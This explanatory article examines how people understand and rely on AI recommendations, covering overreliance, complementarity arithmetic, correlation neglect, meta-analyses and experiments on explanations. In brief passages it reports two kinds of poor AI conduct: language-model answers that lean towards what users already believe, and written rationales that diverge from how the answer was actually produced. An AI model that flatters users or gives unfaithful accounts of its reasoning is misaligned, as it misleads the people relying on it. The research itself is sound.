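# Human understanding of AI recommendations and its effect on human decisions

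## What it means to understand a recommendation

An AI recommendation is an answer or action that an AI system proposes to a person who makes the final decision. Radiologists see suspicious areas marked on a scan, loan officers see a risk score, and judges see an estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend. People also ask chatbots what to do about their health, work and relationships. Often the person cannot follow how the system reached its answer. Researchers in computer science, psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) disagree about whether such advice strengthens or weakens human judgement. They disagree partly because "understanding" a recommendation and "supporting" a person's judgement can each mean several things.

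### The advice situation

Steyvers and Kumar's *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes the basic arrangement, in which the AI supplies a prediction, an explanation or both, and a human makes the final decision. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) breaks this into a repeating cycle. A case arrives, the AI suggests an action (possibly a wrong one), the person considers the suggestion and decides, and the person then learns from the outcome when to trust the next suggestion. In practice the last step often fails. For example, a judge who denies bail never finds out how the defendant would have behaved on release.

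The cycle also does not specify whether the person had a view before the suggestion appeared. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human roles in AI systems, treats this as a separate dimension, because two people with the same place in a process can differ in whether they form their judgement independently of the system or through it. For example, two radiologists may both be responsible for signing the same report, but one who reads the scan before looking at the AI's marks gives a second opinion, while one who starts from the marks may not.

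Reliance means acting on a recommendation, whereas trust is a state of mind. People can rely on a recommendation for reasons other than trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that they also follow advice to save time or reduce their workload. Overreliance is following a wrong recommendation, as when lawyers filed a court brief containing six case citations that a language model had invented. Underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Anyone can eliminate overreliance by ignoring all advice, so a more informative measure is discrimination, a person's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

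Good discrimination makes complementarity possible, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 80 cases in 100 right and the AI gets 90. If the two together get 87, they do better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone. Steyvers and Kumar note that in such a case the doctor could do better by always following the AI, which raises the question of why the doctor is involved, apart from legal and ethical reasons. How much the pair could gain depends on how often they make errors on the same cases. If the doctor is right on six of the ten cases that the AI gets wrong, perfect discrimination would bring the pair to 96. If the doctor also gets all ten wrong, choosing between their answers can't bring the pair above 90.

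A person and an AI may fail to achieve complementarity, where they perform better together than either does alone, because there is nothing to gain from combining them or because the person cannot tell when to rely on the AI. Accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these causes. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) summarises meta-analyses in which people tend to perform better with AI help than alone, but the person and AI together rarely outperform the better of the two.

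### Four kinds of understanding, on one chess move

Chess is a good test case because engines play far better than any human, and some of their moves look wrong to strong players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) studies AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. In one position from the paper, White has opportunities on the kingside (the right-hand side of the board from White's view), and most players would continue there by capturing on h5 with the rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1, which according to the paper begins the only plan that keeps White's advantage. A club player who saw "queen to c1" on a screen would have to decide whether to play it.

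The player might want to know the reasons for the move. Schut and colleagues explain that White regroups the pieces towards the queenside, the opposite wing. This is their own interpretation, since AlphaZero outputs a move and a tree of calculated variations, without any explanation in words. A player who accepts their explanation knows the purpose of the move, but not yet whether it works.

To find that out, the player has to check the recommendation. The published variation runs for eight White moves and ends with the verdict that White is better. If it ended in checkmate, anyone who knows the rules could confirm it. But to confirm that White is better, the player must judge the final position with the same chess sense that led them to prefer the rook capture. The verification cost, the time and effort a person needs to check a recommendation, is therefore high. A second engine would lower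 it but wouldn't help the player understand the plan.

To predict when the engine will be wrong, a person needs a mental model, a picture of how the AI behaves in other positions as well as this one, including where it fails. AlphaZero's general record favours following it, though Schut and colleagues cite work suggesting that small adversarial changes to a position may mislead it. Understanding the queenside plan does not help a player predict how the engine will handle such positions. A player who knows the engine's record well can rely on it sensibly and still find the queen move baffling.

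The player then has to act on the advice, and a chess move, unlike a label on a scan, has to be followed by further good moves. If Black answers by moving a rook to b5, AlphaZero's calculation continues with a pawn advance to a4 and then a king move to a2. If Black instead plays the queen to e5, White's queen must go to c4. A player who has the engine for only one move must find these replies alone. Someone who can't may well score better with the rook capture, even though it is the weaker move when AlphaZero plays the rest of the game. In that case, the recommended queen move would lack what researchers call skill-compatibility, which means that a weaker agent can successfully continue from a stronger agent's action.

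Comprehensibility is a general word for how well a person can grasp a recommendation's reasons, its correctness, its likely errors or how to act on it. Experiments usually measure only part of this. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people, and sorted every quantitative measure of understanding under three functions. For a case *X*, these are the true answer *f*(*X*), the model's answer *g*(*X*), and the model's error *z*(*X*), which is 1 where the two answers differ and 0 where they agree. A person has an approximation of each function, and a study measures how close one of these approximations is to the actual function. Researchers may ask people for the right answer, ask them to predict the model's output, or observe whether they reject its mistakes.

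Knowing the reasons for a recommendation mostly means understanding *g*, the model's decision boundary. Checking a recommendation concerns *z*, the model's error, in a single case, while predicting failures concerns *z* across cases. The scheme doesn't cover the ability to act on advice, which is understandable because the studies used classification tasks, which end once the answer is given.

Chen and colleagues also prove that an explanation derived from the model, which carries information about *g*, cannot improve a person's understanding of *f* or *z* without some assumption about what the person already knows of the task. For example, a perfect account of why AlphaZero chose the queen move helps a player judge the move only if the player already knows some chess. The finding that "explanations improved understanding" is therefore incomplete unless we know which function the experimenters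 measured.

### A better decision now and a better judge later

A recommendation can support a person's judgement by improving the current decision, and also by preserving or building their ability to decide without it. Ibrahim and colleagues make a related distinction between overreliance, which is a failure on a particular occasion, and overdependence, which is a pattern of substituting the system for one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other.

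In a hypothetical example, a trainee radiologist who reads 70% of scans correctly always follows an AI that reads 90% correctly, so the trainee's reports are 90% correct. After a year, the trainee still scores 70% when tested alone, while a fellow trainee who worked without the AI has reached 80%. Patients were better off throughout that year with the trainee who used the AI. They would be worse off with that trainee if the system went down, or if someone had to notice its errors on a kind of scan it reads badly.

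People can also learn from an AI's unfamiliar moves. Schut and colleagues gave four top grandmasters chess positions that illustrated AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, showed them its moves, and then tested them on further positions. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. They saw no recommendations during the test, so their own ability had improved. The study was small, its participants were among the people best able to extract a principle from an example, and it measured improvement by agreement with AlphaZero.

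Ibrahim and colleagues grant that becoming slower at mental arithmetic matters little, since calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more about language models, which people use for writing, reasoning and personal judgement, and which are not reliably right at any of them. Their argument rests on differences between the tools, and how much skill people actually lose is a separate empirical question. Turchi and colleagues want evaluations to measure the development of human capability as well as the quality of the immediate decision. Accuracy measured only with the AI switched on does not show whether a trainee has developed that capability.

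### Cognitive compatibility

Cognitive compatibility here means the fit between how an AI reaches and presents a recommendation and how the person using it decides. For example, a physician may first rule out the dangerous causes of chest pain, while an AI ranks three hundred diagnoses by probability. Moving the dangerous causes to the top of the screen would improve the presentation, but the AI would still produce its ranking by a procedure quite unlike the physician's.

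The literature has no settled definition. The phrase is older than the current interest in AI advice and comes from work on cockpits and control rooms. Robert Taylor, a British human-factors researcher, described it in 1995 as "ease of perceiving, thinking and doing" in line with a person's experience, training and expectations, as quoted in *Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*, an aviation-safety reference page. Taylor turned it into a questionnaire in which operators rate a display on seven-point scales for qualities such as how natural, confusing or familiar it feels. In *Cognitive approach to human-centered systems design* (1996), he linked the idea to displays that match users' mental models. The weakness of the questionnaire is that it relies on self-ratings, and a display can feel natural to operators while misleading them.

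Odeh's *Cognitive-Compatible Human-Machine Interfaces by Combining Ecological Interface Design and Object-Oriented Programming* reports a more behavioural definition by Norbert Streitz, under which an interface is compatible if people make few errors with it, learn it quickly, react fast to its signals and can still work when something unusual happens. Odeh's own definition, written for operators of a distillation column, requires the interface's structures to match the user's reasoning, memory and knowledge. All of these definitions concern machines that show the state of an aircraft or a plant. The working definition adds machines that reach conclusions by their own methods.

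Recent authors mostly use narrower terms. "Strategic conformance", a term from air traffic control, is the match between the solution a machine proposes and the one the person would have chosen. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses "shared mental models" for the common understanding that lets team members coordinate. The closest term is "cognitive alignment", which *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI that reasons similarly to its users and faithfully communicates that reasoning.

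Keswani and colleagues asked 150 Americans to choose between three equally accurate AI systems. One hid its process. The other two explained theirs truthfully, but one reasoned like a human and the other in an alien way. A clear majority preferred the human-like system in 5 of 16 domains, including moral dilemmas, bail and military targeting. But the survey described that system as mirroring "a thoughtful, informed person", so some respondents may have chosen it because it sounded wise rather than because it sounded human. Respondents also didn't make any decisions with the systems, so their answers are evidence of what people want but don't show which system would help them.

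More compatibility may not always be better. Complementarity requires the person and the AI to make different errors, and an AI that reasons exactly as its user does will tend to fail where the user fails. Steyvers and Kumar note that a person and an AI could achieve more together when their predictions are independent, but that people may not find predictions useful if they are too unlike their own. The queen move to c1 is both valuable and hard to accept because the player would not have thought of it.

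### A short history

People have hoped for a partnership with computers since at least 1960, when Joseph Licklider described a "man-computer symbiosis". The first computer advisers that could explain their recommendations were expert systems, programs that applied if–then rules obtained from specialists. A Stanford group built one called MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics. A doctor could ask why it had requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the rules it was actually using. But the rules did not always include the medical reasons behind them. For example, one rule excluded tetracycline for children under eight without giving the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth.

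Aviation researchers approached the question through behaviour. By the 1990s they could study pilots who trusted automated cockpits too much or switched the automation off. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave these two failures their classic names, misuse and disuse, in 1997. In 1995 Taylor and three colleagues had presented an experiment, published in AGARD's *Situation Awareness* (1996), the proceedings of a NATO research symposium. Twelve volunteers performed simulated flight tasks with a computer's help. In some runs the computer announced that it would take over a task completely, then handed it back under heavy load. Only three volunteers noticed. The others compensated without realising the help had stopped, and their trust ratings hardly changed. Taylor and colleagues also warned that dependence on such aids erodes manual skill, though their experiment did not test this.

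Machine learning then replaced readable rules with models that are harder to interpret. A neural network computes its answer from many numerical weights, so researchers in explainable AI built methods to produce an explanation afterwards, such as highlighted features, similar past cases or a short written rationale. Keswani and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers had evaluated fewer than one per cent of these methods for human understanding. Chen and colleagues found that the experiments researchers did run had mixed and sometimes negative results.

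With language models, people can again ask an adviser "why?" and get an answer in plain English. Unlike MYCIN, a language model generates its rationale as text, and Keswani and colleagues point to evidence that such rationales frequently diverge from the computation that produced the answer. The advice has also changed. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a language model's answer can be partly right, or can lean towards what the user already believes. Some questions, such as whether to leave a job, may have no correct answer against which to measure overreliance.

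## How a recommendation changes a person's decision

When a question has a right answer, arithmetic can show how a recommendation affects a person's decisions. For example, a person working alone might be right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases and an AI on 80. If their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the person gets wrong than on the others, both are right on 56 cases (80% of 70). Only the AI is right on 24, only the person on 14, and neither on 6.

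A yes-or-no question has just one wrong answer, so when both are wrong they agree. If the person never abandons an answer that the AI shares, the recommendation matters only in the 38 cases where they disagree. Let *p* be the share of the 24 cases in which the person follows the AI when it is right, and *q* the share of the 14 in which the person follows it when it is wrong. The joint score is

56 + 24*p* + 14(1 − *q*).

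A person with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5 scores 56 + 19.2 + 7 = 82.2, which is better than the person or the AI alone. A more compliant person with *p* = *q* = 0.9 scores 56 + 21.6 + 1.4 = 79.0, getting 2.4 more cases right where the AI was right but 5.6 fewer where it was wrong.

When *p* and *q* are equal, the formula simplifies to 70 + 10*p*, which can't exceed 80, so someone who follows right and wrong advice at the same rate never beats the AI. A person beats the AI only if their correct overrides, 14(1 − *q*), outnumber their mistaken ones, 24(1 − *p*). The person who scores 82.2 has 7 correct overrides and 4.8 mistaken ones.

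Now suppose the AI is right on 95 cases. On average both are right on 66.5, only the AI on 28.5, only the person on 3.5 and neither on 1.5. The same habits give very different results:

| What the person does | AI right on 80 | AI right on 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 70 | 70 |
| Always follows the AI | 80 | 95 |
| *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.9 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.5 | 82.2 | 91.1 |
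| Follows the AI only when it is right | 94 | 98.5 |

With the stronger AI, the compliant person does better than the discriminating one, but both do worse than the AI alone. When the person and the AI disagree, the AI is now right about eight times out of nine. A person who catches half of its errors must accept about 94% of its right advice to match the AI alone. Overriding the AI flawlessly would add only 3.5 correct cases. This arithmetic ignores any effect constant deference might have on the person's own score of 70.

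### Telling right advice from wrong

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can detect something from how readily they report it. Here, the thing to detect is that the AI is right. In each disagreement the person has some sense of how credible the AI's answer is, and follows it if that sense passes a threshold. The standard version of the theory assumes that this sense varies along a bell curve, with a higher average when the AI is right than when it is wrong. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, measures discrimination:

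*d′* = *z*(*p*) − *z*(*q*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The person with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5 has a *d′* of 0.84, while the person with *p* = *q* = 0.9 has a *d′* of zero.

Lowering the threshold raises both *p* and *q* and leaves *d′* unchanged. Telling people to trust the AI more lowers the threshold, and telling them to trust it less raises it. An explanation can also lower the threshold without improving discrimination, so people accept more correct advice and more incorrect advice.

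The best threshold depends on how good the AI is. With a *d′* of 0.84 and an AI that is right on 80 cases, the highest possible score is 82.3, so the person who scores 82.2 would gain almost nothing by trusting the AI more or less. With an AI that is right on 95, a person using the best threshold would override it about once in 850 cases and score 95.02, so someone with this *d′* adds almost nothing to the AI's accuracy.

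People can better judge when to override an AI if they know when their own answers are likely to be wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, link overriding to metacognitive sensitivity, which is how closely a person's confidence tracks whether they are right. Researchers measure it with a "Type 2" curve, which plots the share of a person's right answers above each confidence cut-off against the share of their wrong answers above it. A doctor with high sensitivity can keep the diagnoses they feel sure of and defer to the AI on the rest. But Campagner and colleagues caution that to override well, a person also has to judge how reliable the AI is on the case.

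Accuracy can fall because a person follows the AI too often, too rarely, or on the wrong cases. Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, which does not separate these causes. For example, the person who scores 79 would have done better by always following the AI, which scores 80. Yet 12.6 of this person's 15 avoidable errors came from following wrong advice, which looks like a reason to follow the AI less.

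In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the causes by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the final decision matches the AI's. The baseline is the best score possible from always following the same source, here 80. The benchmark is the score of the ideal decision-maker, who uses all the available information to choose between the two answers in each case. If that information settles every disagreement, the benchmark is 94. Guo and colleagues then calculate what the ideal decision-maker would score if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does.

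The person who scores 82.2 follows the AI in 26.2 disagreements, although the AI is right in only 24. An ideal decision-maker who followed the AI equally often would accept all 24 correct recommendations and 2.2 wrong ones, and score 91.8. So the person loses 2.2 cases to misplaced reliance (94 − 91.8) and 9.6 to poor discrimination (91.8 − 82.2). For the person who scores 79.0, these losses are 10.2 and 4.8. Better discrimination would help the first person most, while the second should start by following the AI less often. To compare studies, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the difference between baseline and benchmark, which is 14 cases here.

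They applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as themselves. Bansal's team had suspected that overreliance was lowering people's performance. The participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than people that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from the human answers, so the experiment had almost no chance of finding complementarity.

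The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker could know. For their main estimates, Guo and colleagues assume that the right choice was knowable in every observed case, so the estimates count some bad luck as poor discrimination. They report that a more conservative estimate supports the same conclusions.

### When the person and the AI rest on the same facts

The arithmetic above assumed independent errors. In practice, a radiologist and an AI often look at the same scan and may both misread it for the same reason. Economists call it correlation neglect when a person treats the AI's answer as new evidence even though it rests on facts they have already weighed.

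*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how serious the mistake can be. One patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, so a flag is 70 times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one. The odds of disease start at 1 to 999. After the doctor's flag they are 70 to 999, a probability of 6.5%. If the AI also flags the patient, using separate evidence, the doctor can multiply the odds by 70 again, which gives 4,900 to 999, or 83%.

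But if the AI has only reprocessed the doctor's evidence, its flag adds nothing and the probability is still 6.5%. A doctor who multiplies the odds by 70 anyway has counted the same evidence twice, and may treat a patient who is probably healthy.

Amin and colleagues turn this into a general model. A person estimates an unknown quantity, such as the price of a house, from many small cues. The person has seen some of the cues and the AI has seen others, and the overlap *λ* is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The model measures the quality of information by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. Write *τ*₀ for the precision of what everyone knows at the outset, *τ*_H for the person's own information and *τ*_A for the AI's. Working alone, the person has an average squared error of 1/*S*, where *S* = *τ*₀ + *τ*_H. If the person then adds the AI's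 estimate as though it were independent, the error becomes

1/(*S* + *τ*_A) + 2*λτ*_A/(*S* + *τ*_A)².

The first term is the error the person would have if the two sources really were independent. The second is the cost of the overlap. Setting the sum greater than 1/*S* and simplifying gives the condition under which the AI makes the person worse:

*λ* > ½ and *τ*_A < *S*(2*λ* − 1).

An informative AI does harm when the person already has more than half of its evidence and the AI is too imprecise to make up for the double counting. Suppose *τ*₀ and *τ*_H are both 1 and the overlap is 70%. The AI then does harm if its precision is below 0.8. At a precision of 0.4, for example, it raises the person's error from 0.500 to 0.514, even though its recommendation contains useful information that would have lowered the error to 0.489 if the person had allowed for the overlap. Between precisions of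 0.8 and about 1.06, the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Above that, the AI alone does best, because the person's double counting makes its estimate worse.

Amin and colleagues show that if an AI improves by drawing more cues at random from the same pool, the share of its cues that the person already knows stays about the same. Access to a different kind of data could change that share.

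The same group later adapted the model to yes-or-no decisions and added trust, in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Trust is a number *β* that multiplies the weight a person gives to the AI's evidence, with 1 as full weight. If a person ignores the overlap completely, a weak AI can do harm only when the overlap *λ* exceeds 1 − *β*/2, which is 50% at full trust and 75% at half trust. Distrust therefore protects people from double counting, but it also makes them underuse a strong AI's advice. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), an account of this work for MIT, describes a radiologist who takes a mistaken diagnosis as confirmed because the AI agrees. An interface designed to prevent this could show the AI's uncertainty and prompt the radiologist to look elsewhere.

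The evidence that people behave this way with AI is weaker than the theoretical argument. Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing a language model's response. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% in the 2,199 usable answers. The data ruled out complete neglect of the overlap, which was also small, at about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The workers gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, even complete neglect would do harm only if the overlap exceeded 86%.

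The workers lost accuracy mainly by discounting good advice. With GPT-4o they reached 85.1% accuracy, while the model alone reached 88.4%. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the model's, using the worker's stated confidence and the model's record on the question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and reached 87.7% accuracy. With Llama, however, the rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that this is because the workers could read the response and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not.

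### How far advice moves a belief

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much a recommendation changed someone's mind. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured the change directly. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. Participants then received advice from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the advice. When an estimate was counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%, participants' accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%. The AI was right 76.3% of the time.

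Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted something they were sure of. When the AI recommended "over", those who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less went from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%, while those just below 50% moved by only about 8 points. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the opposite pattern. The AI recommended "over" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under. If its recommendation is treated as independent evidence, it should move a belief of 2.5% to about 7%, and a belief of 45% to about 69%.

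The large movements may be reasonable, because someone who is often "certain" about a stranger's age is probably overconfident, and a contradiction is a good reason to reconsider. The small movements are harder to defend, because a person near 50% has little information of their own and the AI was right three times in four. Kovach and colleagues told half of the participants how accurate the AI was, but this didn't meaningfully change how far they moved.

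In the same experiment, when participants already put the chance of "over 21" above 62%, the average change after the AI agreed was indistinguishable from zero. A participant who double counted, treating the AI's agreement as independent evidence, would have risen from 70% to about 87%. The AI had only the same photograph, so ignoring its agreement was close to the right response. Participants differed, however, and fewer than half individually passed the test for such a cut-off. Radiologists may also behave differently. Kovach and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which the model that best fitted radiologists' beliefs had them neglecting the overlap between their own information and the AI's, and also giving the AI too little weight.

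Advice can also affect whether a person answers at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants could answer difficult questions or decline to. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, participants almost stopped declining, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unasked. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors brought back some of the "I don't know" answers, but far fewer than people gave without AI. Since the advice was always wrong, the experiments can't show whether people gain or lose overall from advice that is usually right.

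### What happens across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known attempt to combine the evidence. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses its 370 effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, which measures differences in standard deviations so that tasks with different scores can be compared.

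People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When they chose among fixed options, the loss was 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, there was a gain of 0.19, though it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

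The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better, but beat people by 0.46 when people were better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

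A simpler possibility is that people mostly stick to their own answers. Suppose someone follows the AI in 40% of the disagreements where it is right and 15% of those where it is wrong. In the opening example, where the AI is right on 80 cases and the person on 70, this gives a joint score of 77.5, which is below the AI's. If the person is right on 80 and the AI on 70, the same rates give 82.0, which is above both individual scores. The person tells right advice from wrong equally well in both cases, but sticking to their own answers does less harm when those answers are more often right.

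The meta-analysis is partly out of date, because its experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's. The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that the typical one had a single session of 30 cases, without practice or feedback. Participants saw the right answers as they went along in only 10 studies. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.17 in conditions without feedback, and better by 0.12 in conditions with feedback. The evidence for a difference between the conditions is weak, as its 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.69. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about them may explain the difference.

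These results concern people who see advice and then decide. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining separate human and AI judgements has a much better record than this. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a large study of such combinations, in which human and AI errors tended to cancel out.

Campagner and colleagues, writing in October 2026, looked for the exact conditions under which a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. They assume that the person keeps any answer the AI shares. If the AI is more accurate than the person, it must be wrong more often than right in the cases where the person overrides it. This condition, which they call human correction, is both necessary and sufficient. In the opening example, it requires 14(1 − *q*) to exceed 24(1 − *p*). If the person is more accurate, switches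 to the AI's answer must be right more often than wrong. These conditions nearly restate complementarity itself, but a hospital can use them to identify which cases to count.

Campagner and colleagues examined seven sets of clinical data in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three of them, doctors and AI together were more accurate than either alone. One of these was a study of spinal X-rays, where accuracy rose from 79% to 88%, though it involved only seven orthopaedists and twelve images. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the doctors failed to correct its errors. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can lead people to rely on it too much and stop correcting it.

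Their own counts suggest a different explanation. In the four failures, doctors rejected most of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes. Those who had started with the wrong answer accepted right advice only 16 to 41% of the time, while those who had started with the right answer kept it against wrong advice 85 to 91% of the time. In the study of knee scans, for example, the AI had been right in 238 of the 440 cases where doctors overruled it. All the doctors had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's answer, which may have made them less willing to change it.

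## What happens when the AI gives reasons

When an AI recommendation comes without reasons, a person who disagrees with it has little to judge it by except the AI's general record. Developers therefore often add an explanation. To measure its effect, researchers have to compare people who see only the recommendation with people who also see the explanation. Comparing people who get both with people who get neither can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the recommendation. The first study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reveals the prediction and the explanation in stages, which shows what each one changes within the same decision.

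An AI's reasons can change a person's decision by helping them evaluate the advice or by persuading them to accept it. Suppose an AI advises a charity to reject a grant application because the applicant has no working prototype. A reviewer can evaluate this advice by checking the application. If it includes a photograph of the prototype, the advice rests on a mistake. If it contains no sign of a prototype, the reviewer can follow the advice with more confidence. Another reviewer may accept the advice without checking because the reason sounds like something an expert would write. A reason can persuade in this way whether it is true or false.

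An explanation that helps people evaluate the AI's advice should reduce both overreliance and underreliance, because they get better at telling right advice from wrong. An explanation that persuades people to follow the advice should reduce underreliance but increase overreliance. An explanation can also put people off the advice, which increases underreliance and reduces overreliance.

The arithmetic of the previous section shows what each would do to accuracy. Take the same person, who is right on 70 of 100 cases alone and follows the AI in a share *p* of the disagreements where it is right and *q* of those where it is wrong. Suppose that an explanation moves each share by ten percentage points:

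| Effect of the explanation | *p* | *q* | Score if AI is right on 80 | Score if AI is right on 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 82.2 | 76.3 |
| Helps the person evaluate | 0.9 | 0.4 | 86.0 | 80.5 |
| Persuades | 0.9 | 0.6 | 83.2 | 76.3 |
| Puts the person off | 0.7 | 0.4 | 81.2 | 76.3 |

When an explanation raises *p* and *q* equally, the score changes by that rise multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the AI and the person. Here the rise is a tenth and the difference is ten cases, so the score changes by one case. If the AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, explanations can therefore improve their decisions without helping them judge the advice. If the AI and the person are equally accurate, persuasion alone won't improve decisions, so an improvement suggests that people are using the reasons to judge the advice.

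### The experiments that set the question

Most early experiments used an AI that was much better than its users. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists eight earlier results in which explanations improved people's performance. In all eight, the AI alone would have done better than the people using it. In spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI and its explanations, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. With a 36-point gap between people and the AI, an explanation that raised *p* and *q* by ten points each would add 3.6 points to people's scores by persuasion alone.

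One of the eight results comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who asked online workers to estimate house prices with a statistical model's help. Bansal and colleagues report that the workers' average error was $331,000 alone and $232,000 with the model, while the model's own error was $200,000. The full study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), compared models that made identical predictions and differed only in how many features they used and whether people could see how they worked.

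People who saw a simple model's workings could better predict its output, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In Chen and colleagues' terms, they approximated *g*, the model's answer, better and *z*, its error, worse. Neither evaluation nor persuasion accounts for this, but an explanation also takes up attention that people could otherwise give to the case itself.

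Bansal and colleagues then ran the test missing from the earlier experiments. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant, and recruited 1,626 people for three tasks. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether reviews of beers and of books were positive or negative. In the third, they answered the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later re-analysed. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and written arguments for the law-school questions. Some of the explanations came from human experts.

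People working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone in every condition, but the explanations added no significant improvement. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. This is close to the table's result for persuasion with an equally accurate AI. The explanations were compared with answers that came with a confidence figure, which already helps people guess when the AI is wrong. Explanations might have looked better against answers with no confidence figure.

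A pilot study suggests how highlighting can mislead. Three groups of 50 workers each judged 50 beer reviews. One group saw highlights only on the words that supported the AI's answer, and another also saw the words against it highlighted in a second colour. One review opened favourably but ended unfavourably, and a reader who saw highlights only on the opening could easily miss the ending. Highlighting both sides made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but their overall accuracy was lower than with one-sided highlights. In the main study, Bansal and colleagues showed the case for the alternative only when the AI was unsure, which didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

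These results agree with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations made no significant difference to performance on average. An average effect near zero has at least two possible causes. People may ignore explanations, or explanations may help when the advice is right and do equal harm when it is wrong. Overall accuracy can't distinguish these, so an experiment has to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

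### A field experiment with written rationales

The studies above used simple classifiers and mostly explained recommendations by highlighting words. Language models can write a paragraph of reasons for any recommendation. A group led by Jacqueline Lane and Léonard Boussioux tested such paragraphs on real decisions with MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for social ventures and offers up to $1 million in funding. The ventures in the experiment had entered MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge.

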